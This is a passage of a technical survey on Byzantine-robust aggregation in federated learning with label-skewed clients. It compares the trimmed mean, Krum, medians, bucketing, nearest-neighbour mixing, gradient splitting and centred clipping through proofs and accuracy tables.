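Krum, Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and ProDiGy all require the server to declare the number of attackers, *f*, which it rarely knows. ProDiGy discards *f* clients in every round. If only *a* clients are attackers, it must discard at least *f* − *a* honest clients, even if it identifies every attacker. With 100 clients, *f* = 20 and five attackers, it discards at least 15 of the 95 honest clients, or 16%. Ergisi and colleagues acknowledge that ProDiGy works best when the estimate of *f* is accurate.

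Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, prove that overestimating f harms a much wider class of rules. They consider any rule whose squared error, with up to f attackers, is guaranteed to be at most a constant times the variance of the honest updates. To see why, suppose that exactly f of n clients have flu patients and send 1 for a flu feature, while the others send 0. The server can't rule out that all f flu clients are attackers. If they are, the honest updates have zero variance, and the guarantee forces the rule to return exactly 0.

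The rule receives the same updates if all the clients are honest, so it must return 0 then too, although the correct average is f/n. The squared error is (f/n)² and the variance is (f/n)(1 − f/n), which makes the ratio f/(n − f). If a of the clients who send 0 are attackers, the same calculation over the n − a honest clients gives

f/(n − a − f)

Chen and colleagues show that no rule with this guarantee can have a smaller constant, and that Krum comes within a fixed factor of this minimum if the server first averages each update with its nearest neighbours. With 16 clients and no attackers, the ratio is 0.07 for f = 1, 0.33 for f = 4 and 0.78 for f = 7. The possible error is this ratio times the variance of the honest updates, so overestimating f by the same amount does more harm when clients hold different classes.

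An experiment confirms this for a trimmed mean that drops the f largest and f smallest values. Each of the 16 clients held the same amount of CIFAR-10 data. In the runs with attackers, four clients sent random noise.

| Declared f | No attackers, alpha 10 | No attackers, alpha 1 | No attackers, alpha 0.1 | Four attackers, alpha 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 78.8% | 65.6% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 79.5% | 77.3% | 62.3% | 12.9% |
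| 2 | 79.6% | 77.1% | 53.0% | 9.2% |
| 4 | 77.9% | 76.8% | 48.5% | 54.6% |
| 7 | 77.9% | 75.0% | 43.4% | 43.7% |

Defending against seven attackers when there were none led to a drop of about 2 points with nearly IID data and 22 points at alpha 0.1. The largest single drop at alpha 0.1 was 9 points, when f was raised from 1 to 2. Each client there has about 1.8 effective classes, so the equivalent of only about three of the 16 clients hold any given class. Cutting the two highest values can therefore remove most of the updates that would teach the model that class.

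At f = 7 and alpha 0.1, accuracy was almost the same with four attackers as with none, so the loss came from the choice of f. Declaring too few attackers was far worse, because with four attackers and f below 4, accuracy at alpha 0.1 was close to guessing. A cautious operator will therefore tend to set f too high, and at alpha 0.1 each increase lowers accuracy even with no attackers.

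## What differing honest updates cost once some clients attack

Most of the losses described so far came from aggregation rules that handle differences between honest clients badly. Those differences also help attackers. When honest updates are nearly identical, an attacker has to send nearly the same update to go unnoticed, but when they are widely spread, a harmful update can look no more unusual than an honest one.

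Suppose nine honest hospitals and two attackers each send a value for one entry of the update, and the server takes the median. If the honest values all lie between 0.9 and 1.1, so does the median, whatever the attackers send. Now suppose the entry belongs to a flu feature, and four honest hospitals send 1 while five send 0, so the honest average is 0.44. The attackers can make the median 1 by sending 1, or keep it at 0 by sending 0, and honest hospitals also sent both of these values.

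When honest updates differ because of their classes, an attacker can also hide an error that has nothing to do with classes. Bao and He observed that under label skew, attackers could move the result of several rules a long way even in directions where the honest updates agreed. The seven hospitals from the earlier example show how this can happen with Krum. Suppose each hospital's update has a fourth entry equal to 0, and an attacker sends the hospitals' exact average in the first three entries and a number h in the fourth. With f = 1, Krum selects the attacker's update for any h up to 0.6, because an update in the middle is closer to the hospitals' updates than most of those are to one another. An error of 0.6 is about as long as the honest average. If all seven hospitals had sent identical updates, Krum would have rejected the attacker's update for any h other than 0.

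Some attacks scale with the spread of the honest updates. In the attack called "a little is enough", the attackers estimate the average and standard deviation of the honest updates, and send the average minus a small multiple of the standard deviation. In the earlier bias example with batches of 100, a typical honest update is about 0.09 from the average if every client holds all ten classes, and 0.64 if each holds two. The attackers could therefore send updates about seven times as far from the average in the second case. Karimireddy and colleagues report that this attack is much stronger on non-IID data.

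### Copying an honest client

Karimireddy and colleagues also designed an attack, called mimic, that needs no false values. In every round, all the Byzantine clients copy the update of the same honest client. The server can't filter out the copies by examining the updates, because they are identical to the honest client's. ProDiGy, which penalises updates for being too alike, would penalise the honest client's update too.

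The experiments with the mimic attack used MNIST and 25 clients, five of them attackers. All digits were equally common, and in the non-IID runs the images were sorted by digit before being divided among the 20 honest clients.

| Rule | Accuracy, IID clients | Accuracy, clients split by digit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.20% | 92.73% |
| Centred clipping | 93.16% | 91.53% |
| Geometric median | 92.92% | 78.93% |
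| Coordinate-wise median | 90.80% | 64.27% |
| Krum | 90.36% | 37.33% |

Copying did almost no harm to plain averaging because it changed the classes' weights only moderately. With 20 honest clients and ten digits, about two clients hold each digit. Five copies raise the weight of the copied digit from 10% to 28% and lower each of the others from 10% to 8%, so the model still learns all ten. Krum, by contrast, selects the update that appears most typical, which favors an update that six clients send.

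The changes in the class weights add up to 0.36. Bao and He show that copying can shift the average class mix by at most twice the attackers' share, a limit of 0.4 here. They point out that a rule that treats honest clients fairly has to keep the copies, so an error proportional to the attackers' share is unavoidable. Erbani and colleagues prove that, by the same measure, attackers shift the mix most when they put all their weight on the class that honest clients hold least.

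### G, B and kappa

The mimic attack is one case of a general problem, which is that the server cannot tell whether an unusual update comes from an attacker or from an honest client with rare and valuable data. Karimireddy and colleagues used this argument to prove that attackers can force an error proportional to their share of the clients times the spread of the honest gradients, however long training lasts.

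Theorists describe that spread with two constants, G and B. Let g_i be the gradient on all of client i's data, and g the average of these gradients over the honest clients. The constants must satisfy, for every setting of the model's weights,

average of ‖g_i − g‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖g‖²

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. G covers disagreement that remains when the average gradient is zero and training has nothing left to gain. B covers disagreement that shrinks along with the average gradient.

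The seven hospitals with a bias-only model have only the first kind of difference. As in the earlier Krum example, their differences stay the same throughout training, so G² = 0.65 and B = 0. A large network that can classify every client's examples correctly may have only the second kind, because all the clients' gradients shrink to zero together.

Most earlier analyses used G alone. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show with a small example why that is too narrow. Two clients fit a model with a single weight θ by least squares. With their data, one client has the gradient θ and the other always has the gradient 0. The average squared deviation from the mean gradient is θ²/4, which grows without limit as θ grows, so no fixed G can bound it. The square of the average gradient is also θ²/4, so G = 0 and B = 1 fit exactly.

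A third constant, the robustness coefficient κ (kappa), describes the aggregation rule. It is the constant in the guarantee from the previous section:

‖result − honest average‖² ≤ κ · average of ‖honest update − honest average‖²

The inequality must hold whichever n − f clients are honest. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) introduced this definition and proved that κ can't be lower than f/(n − 2f), the earlier formula for the case where the declared number of attackers is correct. The paper also derived κ for the common rules. The table leaves out constant factors, and r stands for f/(n − 2f).

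| Rule | κ | 20 clients, f = 2 | 20 clients, f = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | r | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Trimmed mean | r(1 + r) | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Krum | 1 + r | 1.13 | 1.33 |
| Coordinate-wise and geometric median | (1 + r)² | 1.27 | 1.78 |

For the trimmed mean, κ falls towards zero as f does. For Krum and the medians, κ stays above 1, which is consistent with their large errors when no client attacked. Nearest-neighbour mixing averages each update with those closest to it before the rule runs, and this reduces κ for these rules to the order of the lowest possible value.

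### How many attackers are too many

Putting the two inequalities together shows why a federation can break down well before half of its clients are attackers. If clients send full gradients, the rule's squared error is at most κG² + κB²‖g‖². If κB² is 1 or more, this allows an error as long as the average gradient itself, so attackers may be able to cancel every step. If κB² is below 1, training is sure to make progress until the error limit catches up with the gradient, which happens at

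‖g‖² = κG² / (1 − κB²)

With the lowest possible κ, this equals f·G² / (n − (2 + B²)f), and the condition κB² < 1 becomes f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

The calculation only shows what a good rule can guarantee, but *Robust Distributed Learning* proves that no other method can do much better. Once the attacking fraction reaches 1/(2 + B²), called the breakdown point, no method can guarantee any limit on the error. Below it, for every method there are cases in which the squared length of the final gradient is at least

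(1/4) · f·G² / (n − (2 + B²)f)

If B is zero, the breakdown point is one half, the value that researchers had long assumed. For 20 clients, the formula gives these minimum errors in multiples of G²:

| Attackers | B² = 0 | B² = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 0.054 | 0.094 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.125 | no limit |

With B² = 2, going from two attackers to four raises the minimum error sixfold, from G²/24 to G²/4, and with five there is no guarantee. Attackers may also slow training. In the upper bound, the rate of progress is multiplied by 1 − κB². With four attackers and the best possible κ, this factor is one third, so training could take three times as many steps. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether a better method could avoid this slowdown.

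The proof constructs two scenarios that look the same to the server. It divides the clients into three groups, with these losses for a model θ:

- f clients have the loss (α/2)·‖θ − z‖², which is lowest at a model z.
- f clients have the loss (α/2)·‖θ‖², which is lowest at 0.
- The other n − 2f clients have the loss (1/2K)·‖θ‖², which is also lowest at 0 but nearly flat if K is large.

In one scenario, the clients with the steep loss around 0 are the attackers. The honest clients are the group around z and the nearly flat group, and their best model is close to z. In the other scenario, the group around z are the attackers, and the best model is 0. The attackers behave exactly as honest clients with those losses would, so the server receives the same updates in both scenarios and has to return the same model, which must be wrong in at least one of them.

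The error depends on the distance between z and 0, which G limits, and on how flat the large group's losses can be, which B limits. With 20 clients, B² = 2 and four attackers, those losses can be at most about 19 times flatter than the others. With five attackers, that ratio has no limit, so z can be arbitrarily far from 0 and the error arbitrarily large. In a class-restricted federation, the nearly flat group could be the hospitals without flu patients, whose data can't determine how the model should recognise flu.

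The theorem describes the worst case, and a real federation may do better. It also assumes that the server has no information about the data except what clients send. A server with its own trusted flu X-rays might be able to distinguish the two scenarios.

Allouah and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST with a logistic regression model, ten honest clients that each held a single digit, and one to nine attackers that sent the negative of their gradients. They combined nearest-neighbour mixing with Krum, the trimmed mean and the two medians. All four versions withstood three attackers but failed to converge with four or more, when attackers made up over a quarter of the clients. A breakdown point of one quarter corresponds to B² = 2. This match with the theory is only suggestive, because B is hard to measure and the tested rules don't reach the lowest possible κ, so they may fail before the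 theoretical limit.

### A majority for every class

Bao and He approach the limit through classes instead of gradients. With IID data, honest clients only have to outnumber attackers overall, but they argue that under label skew the honest clients holding each class have to outnumber the attackers. If three honest hospitals treat flu and four attackers all send the same false update, the attackers can pass for the flu hospitals. A rule that keeps any group of three or more similar updates, so that the flu hospitals are included, also has to keep the attackers' update, which can be anything they choose.

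Formally, they require any n − 2f honest clients to be enough to reconstruct the whole simplex of class gradients. If each client holds one class, any such group must include at least one holder of every class. Such a group leaves out f of the n − f honest clients, so every class needs more than f honest holders. Among 100 clients with equally common classes, this allows at most 32 attackers for two classes, 24 for three and eight for ten. With IID data, the limit would be 49.

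In the MNIST test above, each digit had a single honest holder, so even one attacker violates this condition. The four rules still withstood three attackers, who reversed their gradients but didn't try to pass for holders of a digit. The condition therefore describes what a server can guarantee against the cleverest attackers, and cruder attacks may fail even when it doesn't hold.

### When attackers can only mislabel their data

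These limits all assume that attackers can send any update, but many real attackers are weaker. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a secure email system in which hackers mark spam as legitimate mail but can't alter the software that trains the filter. The poisoned clients follow the protocol exactly but train on data with some or all of the labels wrong.

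Wrong labels can change an update only by a limited amount. In softmax regression, a classifier with only an output layer, the gradient for one example is (p_c − t_c) times the features, as derived earlier. A false label only changes which class has t_c = 1, so the gradient still can't be longer than twice the length of the features. Peng and colleagues write A for the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the honest average, and ξ for the largest such distance among honest clients. When each honest client holds one class that no other honest client has, A is at most of the same order as ξ, so a mislabelling client's gradient is roughly no farther from the honest average than an honest client's can be.

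Plain averaging does well in this case. If a fraction δ of the clients is poisoned, they move the average by at most δA, so the squared error is at most of order δ²A². Peng and colleagues prove that no method that treats clients alike can guarantee an error of lower order than δ² times the smaller of A² and ξ². If A and ξ are of the same order, averaging therefore has the best possible order of error for any share of poisoned clients. The table compares averaging with three robust rules, including FABA, which repeatedly discards the update farthest from the current average.

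| Rule | Order of squared error | 10% poisoned | 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | δ²ξ² | 0.01 ξ² | 0.09 ξ² |
| Trimmed mean | δ²ξ² / (1 − 2δ)² | 0.016 ξ² | 0.56 ξ² |
| FABA | δ²ξ² / (1 − 3δ)² | 0.02 ξ² | 9 ξ² |
| Centred clipping | δξ² | 0.1 ξ² | 0.3 ξ² |
| Lower bound | δ²ξ² | 0.01 ξ² | 0.09 ξ² |

The formulas leave out constant factors, so the growth from one column to the next is more informative than the individual numbers. The lower bound contains δ² where Karimireddy and colleagues' bound contains δ, but the two are compatible because ξ measures the most unusual honest client, while the earlier bound uses an average over all honest clients.

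Peng and colleagues trained softmax regression and a small network on MNIST, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with one of ten clients poisoned. The poisoned client either replaced each label b with 9 − b or used the label to which the current model gave the lowest probability. When each client held one class, averaging was the most accurate rule in all three cases, ahead of the trimmed mean, FABA, centred clipping and LFighter. It generally stayed ahead with two or three poisoned clients, but with IID data it was clearly the worst rule in softmax regression.

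The one-class experiment is unusually hard for filters because the poisoned client is the only holder of its class, so removing it leaves the model with nine classes to learn from. Peng and colleagues also varied the Dirichlet parameter and the share of flipped labels for the small MNIST network, with more varied results.

| Alpha | Poisoned client's labels flipped | Average | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
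|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 94.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 94.1% | 92.5% | 94.0% | 91.7% | 91.3% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 94.2% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 92.0% | 89.4% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 83.3% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 94.5% | 80.5% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 83.1% | 81.5% | 74.4% | 94.0% | 75.1% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 94.6% | 91.6% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 80.1% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 85.1% | 82.8% | 77.3% | 81.6% | 72.6% |

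At alpha 0.1, a common setting for severe skew, FABA and LFighter beat averaging by 11 points when the poisoned client flipped all its labels. They did worse than averaging when it flipped only 40% of them, probably because a client with partly correct labels is harder to identify. Averaging was best at alpha 0.01, where most clients have barely more than one class.

Even there, averaging didn't resist the attack better than the other rules. It lost 9.5 points when all the labels were flipped, compared with 7.5 for the trimmed mean and 5.2 for LFighter. Averaging still scored highest because the robust rules had lost between 3 and 14 points before any label was flipped. For this kind of attack, a robust rule is worth using only if it prevents more damage than it causes by discarding or shortening honest updates.

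The result doesn't extend to attackers who control what their clients send, because they can make A as large as they like, and a single enormous vector ruins the average. Plain averaging is therefore reasonable under extreme label skew only if the operator has good reason to believe that clients run the correct software and can do nothing worse than mislabel their data.

### Newer theory

Two papers show that better optimisation can't remove the error. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) constructs two training problems that have different best models but for which a robust rule returns identical results, so no training method based on that rule can solve both. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) gives an example with only two honest clients and a single weight x. Their losses are (m + a)x²/2 + bx and (m − a)x²/2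 − bx, which average to mx²/2, with the minimum at 0. Each client's gradient differs from the average by ax + b, so a contributes to B and b to G. The paper constructs a rule that satisfies the κ guarantee but makes training minimise a different function. The same construction works when training uses momentum.

These limits are less severe under some conditions. Karimireddy and colleagues showed that if G = 0, as in a network large enough to fit every client's data, training can reach the true optimum despite attackers. As the model improves, the honest gradients shrink together, which makes an attacker's update easier to notice. Their proof requires the attackers' share to be below 1/(60cB²), where c is a constant that depends on the aggregation rule. With B² = 2 and c = 1, that is fewer than one client in 120. The later analysis in *Robust Distributed Learning* requires only κB² < 1, which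 is much less strict.

*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) restates the breakdown point and offers a way to bound B² using the similarity in curvature between clients' losses. This fits the two-scenario proof, where the damage depends on one group's losses being much flatter than the rest. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) tracks how disagreement between clients changes during training, instead of assuming one bound for all possible models. For regression, it obtains a convergence bound for any attacking fraction below one half, provided κ is of order f/n. Regression predicts numbers, so the result doesn't cover classifiers whose clients lack whole classes.

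*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) bounds the difference between honest clients' gradients only at the starting model. Such a bound always exists, which avoids the problem with least squares described above. But the convergence guarantee still depends on the bound's size, so it is weaker when honest gradients start out very different.

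### Sampling clients each round

The limits above assume that every client takes part in every round. In practice, the server usually samples only a few clients per round, and attackers can by chance be a majority of that sample. If the server samples one client per round and 10% of clients are attackers, the probability that it picks no attackers in 100 rounds is about 0.003%.

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, calculate how large the samples must be. Let q be the attackers' share of all clients and T the number of rounds. To avoid an attacking majority in every round with probability P, it is enough to sample about

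ln(4T/(1 − P)) / (−½ · ln(4q(1 − q)))

clients per round. For 500 rounds and a probability of 99%, this gives about 25 clients if 10% are attackers, 55 if 20% are and 140 if 30% are. In a test on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, with 150 clients and 30 attackers, training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients. Larger samples also reduce the error, but only up to a point. With 1,000 clients and 20% attackers, sampling about a fifth of them already gives the best possible order of error.

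Under label skew, keeping attackers below half of each sample may not be enough. If B² = 2, they must stay below a quarter. In a very large federation with 10% attackers, the paper's condition for staying below a quarter requires samples of about 120 clients, compared with 25 for staying below half.

A small sample also forces the server to prepare for a much larger share of attackers than there really is. In one experiment with 150 clients, 15 of them attackers, Allouah and colleagues sampled 26 clients per round and set the rule to withstand 11 attackers, which is 42% of the sample, when the true share was 10%. This raises the lowest possible κ from 0.125 to 2.75. If a fifth of the honest clients hold a given class, a sample of 26 contains about five of them, far fewer than the 11 attackers the rule allows for. By Bao and He's condition, the server then can't guarantee that it will protect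 that class.

In the 2024 analysis, the error that attackers cause is proportional to σ²/K + ζ², where σ² measures sampling noise, K is the number of local steps and ζ² measures the differences between clients' true gradients. More local steps, like larger batches, therefore reduce the noise term but not ζ². The step size in the analysis also shrinks as K grows, which limits how far clients drift apart.

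*Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) also warns that attackers can exceed the number an aggregation rule can tolerate in a single round, even when they are a minority of all clients. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) argues that earlier theory requires sampling too many clients per round for efficient communication. It proposes that the server store each client's latest momentum, a running average of its gradients, and aggregate the stored values of absent clients with the new ones. This prevents an unlucky sample from giving attackers a majority, but rarely sampled clients contribute old information.

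## Repairs that make updates more alike before aggregation

The error that attackers can cause grows with the spread of the honest updates. A server can't change its clients' data, but it can make their updates more alike by averaging, splitting or shortening them before it combines them. The repairs in this section need no data or labels at the server. They can't beat the lower bounds on the error, but some come within a constant factor of them.

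### Averaging random groups

Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing. In each round, the server shuffles the updates, divides them into groups of s, averages each group, and applies a rule such as the median to the averages. They prove that the expected squared distance between two averages of honest updates is s times smaller than that between two individual honest updates. Because the groups change every round, no client is consistently the outlier.

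Bucketing with s = 2 splits the seven hospitals from the earlier example into three pairs and one single hospital. Averaged over all shuffles, the mean squared distance of the aggregator's inputs from the true average falls from 0.65 to 0.37. In one possible shuffle, each heart hospital is paired with a pneumonia hospital, the third pneumonia hospital is paired with a flu hospital, and the other flu hospital is alone. The median of the four group averages is then (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), which is 0.09 from the true average. Without bucketing, the median is zero and the distance is 0.59. Over all shuffles, the root-mean-square distance of the bucketed median from the true average is 0.20.

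The drawback of bucketing is that one attacker spoils a whole group, so the attackers' share can grow by a factor of s. With 20 clients in pairs, four attackers can reach at most four of the ten averages. Five attackers can reach half of them, and have a 52% chance of doing so in each round. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same limit on MNIST. With 20 clients, the rules tested withstood at least six attackers without bucketing, but failed with more than four after bucketing.

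In the theory of Karimireddy and colleagues, groups can be larger when attackers are rarer. If 10% of clients are attackers, Krum can use groups of two and the medians can use groups of five. In their experiments, groups of two were usually enough. The table shows accuracy with groups of two (s = 2) in the two MNIST tests described earlier. The first test has common and rare digits and no attackers. In the second, five of the 25 clients copy an honest one.

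| Rule | No attackers, with bucketing | Gain in points | Mimic attack, with bucketing | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 93.3% | 3.4 | 53.2% | 15.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 95.6% | 15.2 | 78.6% | 14.3 |
| Geometric median | 97.3% | 14.7 | 91.2% | 12.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 0.0 | 92.6% | 1.0 |

Bucketing helped every selection or median rule but didn't fully repair them. In the test without attackers, the four most common digits made up about 94% of the images, so Krum's 93.3% accuracy is what a model would score if it classified only those four correctly.

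### Averaging each update with its neighbours

Nearest-neighbour mixing, from *Fixing by Mixing*, groups updates by distance rather than at random. The server replaces each client's update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including the update itself. It then applies the aggregation rule to the n mixed updates.

In the hospital example with f = 1, each mixed update is the average of the updates from six of the seven hospitals. The original updates were 0.70 to 0.88 from the true average, and the mixed ones are at most 0.15 from it. Krum still returns a single vector, but it now includes all three diseases.

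Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing works in every round, whatever the attackers send. The mean squared distance of the honest clients' mixed updates from the true honest average is at most 8f/(n − f) times what it was before. If the aggregation rule has a robustness coefficient κ, the combination has a coefficient of at most

8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

For the medians and Krum, this shrinks in proportion to the attackers' share, as the lowest possible κ does. But the constant 8 is large, so with 100 clients and five attackers, the proven κ of the median falls only from 4.5 to 2.3. Wang and colleagues point out that the formula improves on the original κ only if the attackers' share is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is always less than one ninth. With seven hospitals and f = 1, the factor is 8/6, which guarantees no reduction, although the actual reduction is at least thirtyfold. The proof therefore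 establishes how the error scales, but experiments are needed to measure how well mixing works in a small federation.

Mixing becomes weaker as f grows, because each client is averaged with fewer others. With f = 3, the hospitals' mixed updates are 0.28 to 0.52 from the true average. Rare classes are at particular risk, because if at most f clients hold a class and their updates are the farthest from everyone else's, no other client's mixed update includes theirs. The server can't avoid this by mixing differently, since f attackers could send exactly such updates.

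The server also has to compare every pair of updates. For 50 clients that means 1,225 comparisons, each over all the model's weights, and for 1,000 clients about 500,000. Erbani and colleagues consider this too much computation for large-scale training, although Allouah and colleagues had pointed out that Krum requires the same order of computation. The number of comparisons depends on how many clients take part in a round, so this is still practical for a large federation that samples 50 at a time. Later work often builds on *Fixing by Mixing*. For example, *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) applies mixing before the trimmed mean and both medians.

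### Bucketing and mixing under strong label skew

Allouah and colleagues object that bucketing reduces the spread only on average over the shuffles. In a bad round, similar clients may land in the same groups. For the seven hospitals, one shuffle in 35 produces only same-disease pairs, and the mean squared distance from the true average is then 0.63, almost the same as the original 0.65. Attackers can do the most damage in such rounds, which no choice of s can rule out.

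They compared the two methods on MNIST at alpha 0.1, or about 1.8 effective classes per client, with four attackers among 17 clients. The attackers used five strategies, including "a little is enough", mimic, flipped labels and reversed gradients. The table gives each rule's accuracy under the attack that lowered it most. Each accuracy is the best reached at any point in training, averaged over five seeds, so the final model could be less accurate. Plain averaging without attackers reached 98.0%.

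| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Every rule had its highest worst-case score with mixing, but mixing was not best against every attack. Against the "a little is enough" attack, the geometric median scored 92.0% alone and 81.3% with mixing. Against reversed gradients, it scored 91.3% with bucketing and 86.3% with mixing. With bucketing, all four rules scored at least 94% against the mimic attack.

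The median and the trimmed mean have identical results with bucketing because they become the same rule. Pairing 17 clients makes nine groups, and four attackers can corrupt four of them. A trimmed mean that cuts four values from each end then keeps only the middle one, which is the median. The trimmed mean's improvement with mixing is more surprising, because its κ was already of the best possible order. Allouah and colleagues suspect that an average-case analysis, rather than a worst-case one, would explain it.

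Bucketing still failed on CIFAR-10 when the skew was weaker. With only two of the 17 clients running the "a little is enough" attack, the median with bucketing stayed at about 10% accuracy at both alpha 1 and alpha 10. All the versions with mixing did much better, and their accuracy rose as the skew decreased.

Mixing can also fail when each client holds too few classes. Wang and colleagues gave each of 20 clients some randomly chosen MNIST images and filled the rest of its share, a fraction ρ, from a list sorted by digit. A client's effective number of classes is about 3.1 at ρ = 0.5, 2.4 at 0.6 and 1.5 at 0.8. At ρ = 0.5, the rules with mixing stayed accurate even with nine attackers. With six attackers, mixing helped up to ρ = 0.6, but the trimmed mean, both medians and a form of clipping all failed above 0.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because, as honest clients move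 apart, their nearest neighbours are more likely to include attackers.

### Scoring clients piece by piece

Gradient splitting, or GAS, addresses two failures that Liu and colleagues observed on non-IID data. Rules that tried to keep all the honest updates let in many attackers, while stricter rules kept the attackers out but lost too many honest clients. GAS uses a robust rule only to judge the clients, and then averages all but f of them:

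1. The server randomly divides the entries of the update into p pieces, using the same division for every client.
2. It applies an existing robust rule to each piece separately, which gives a reference for that piece.
3. It measures how far each client's piece is from the reference, and adds up the client's distances over all pieces.
4. It averages the complete updates of the n − f clients with the lowest totals.

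A poor reference does less harm here than it would as the final result. For the seven hospitals, the median reference is zero in every entry. All the hospitals then have the same total, so with f = 1 the server drops an arbitrary one. The average of the other six is within 0.15 of the true average.

Splitting updates into pieces helps because attacks are harder to hide in many small comparisons than in one high-dimensional comparison. In Liu and colleagues' bound, the error falls as the number of pieces grows. But summing the distances makes a large change confined to one piece harder to detect, because it affects only one term. Suppose an honest update typically differs from the reference by 1 in each of 10,000 entries. If an attacker adds 50 to one entry, the distance over the whole vector rises by 12%, but the sum over 100 equal pieces rises by only 4%.

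Liu and colleagues tested GAS on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, ten of them attackers. The table shows accuracy under the "a little is enough" attack before and after adding GAS. Bulyan selects updates by applying Krum repeatedly and then trims their entries. DnC removes outliers along the direction in which the updates vary most.

| Base rule | Alpha 0.3 | Alpha 0.5 | Alpha 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 12.2% → 52.8% | 37.0% → 55.7% | 31.0% → 55.6% |
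| Bulyan | 28.2% → 42.8% | 30.6% → 48.9% | 44.7% → 51.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 25.6% → 41.0% | 28.8% → 46.6% | 34.0% → 53.3% |
| Geometric median | 20.1% → 48.8% | 15.4% → 52.7% | 18.1% → 53.3% |
| DnC | 60.0% → 60.2% | 61.1% → 61.9% | 62.2% → 62.5% |

GAS produces large gains for every rule except DnC, which without GAS already did better than all the other rules with it. DnC was less dependable on FEMNIST, where each client's data comes from a real writer. One attack cut its accuracy there to 8.3%, and adding GAS raised it to 74.4%.

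Liu and colleagues conclude that GAS helps more when the data are more skewed. In this table, this holds for Multi-Krum and Bulyan, but the two medians gained less at alpha 0.3 than at 0.7. Even alpha 0.3 corresponds to about three effective classes per client, so these results don't show how GAS performs when clients hold only one or two.

At alpha 0.5, GAS was more accurate than bucketing in 35 of 36 combinations of rule and attack. Its average advantage was 9 points for Multi-Krum and about 2 to 4 points for the other rules. With Multi-Krum, GAS reached 55% accuracy with 100 pieces, 64% with 10,000 and 58% when every entry was its own piece.

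### Limiting influence by clipping

Centred clipping doesn't choose between clients. The server starts from a guess v of the average, for which it can use the previous round's result, and shortens any update that is more than a radius τ away from it. It then averages the shortened differences:

result = v + (1/n) · Σ (x_i − v) · min(1, τ/‖x_i − v‖)

Here x_i is client i's update. No client can move the result by more than τ/n, and no client's weight falls to zero. If every update is within distance τ of v, v cancels out and the result is the plain average.

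This probably explains why clipping kept 98.78% accuracy in the test with common and rare digits, where the selection and median rules lost whole classes. Karimireddy and colleagues set the radius to 10/(1 − β), where β is the momentum coefficient explained below, and didn't tune it for each attack. If the honest updates were within that radius, clipping left them unchanged, which would fit plain averaging's almost identical 98.75%. The test had no attackers, so it shows that clipping can be harmless without an attack but doesn't measure how well clipping protects the model.

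A small radius can distort the result, depending on the server's starting guess, v. In the hospital example, if the server starts from v = 0, a radius of 0.5 halves every update and therefore the average. The model learns more slowly but keeps the right balance of diseases. If the server starts from a pneumonia update, (1, 0, 0), the same radius gives (0.80, 0.10, 0.10), which strongly favours pneumonia. Repeating the calculation from each new result would reduce this bias.

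Karimireddy and colleagues combine clipping with client momentum. Instead of its latest gradient g, each client sends a running average

m_new = β · m + (1 − β) · g

Momentum with β = 0.9 reduces the variance of the sampling noise to about 5% of its original value if the model changes slowly, so attackers have less noise to hide in. But like larger batches, momentum doesn't reduce the differences between updates that come from class mix. In Karimireddy and colleagues' experiments, momentum alone was not enough against the strongest attacks on non-IID data, but momentum with bucketing was.

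They recommend centred clipping for practical use, and the geometric median with bucketing and momentum where a suitable clipping radius is hard to find. Clipping can also be added to other rules, which *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) tested on MNIST with a heterogeneous split and five attackers among 20 clients. Both medians, already combined with bucketing, did as well or better with clipping. Only the clipped versions withstood an attack that pushes the model back towards its starting weights, although according to the same work, other attacks might hurt clipping more.

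### Where clipping fails

Clipping limits an attacker's influence but doesn't remove it. Wang and colleagues prove that centred clipping is equivalent to minimising the Huber loss, which grows with the square of the distance up to the clipping radius τ and linearly beyond it. An attacker outside the radius therefore keeps the maximum influence that clipping allows, however implausible its update is. Even if the server starts from the true average, attackers who make up a fraction δ of clients and all push in the same direction move the result by δτ in one step. With the radius that their theory recommends, this shift is 40% of the honest updates' root-mean-square spread when 20% of clients are attackers.

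The bound on κ for clipping is 1 when 10% of clients are attackers, 4 at 20% and about 14 at 30%. It assumes that the server knows the spread of the honest updates.

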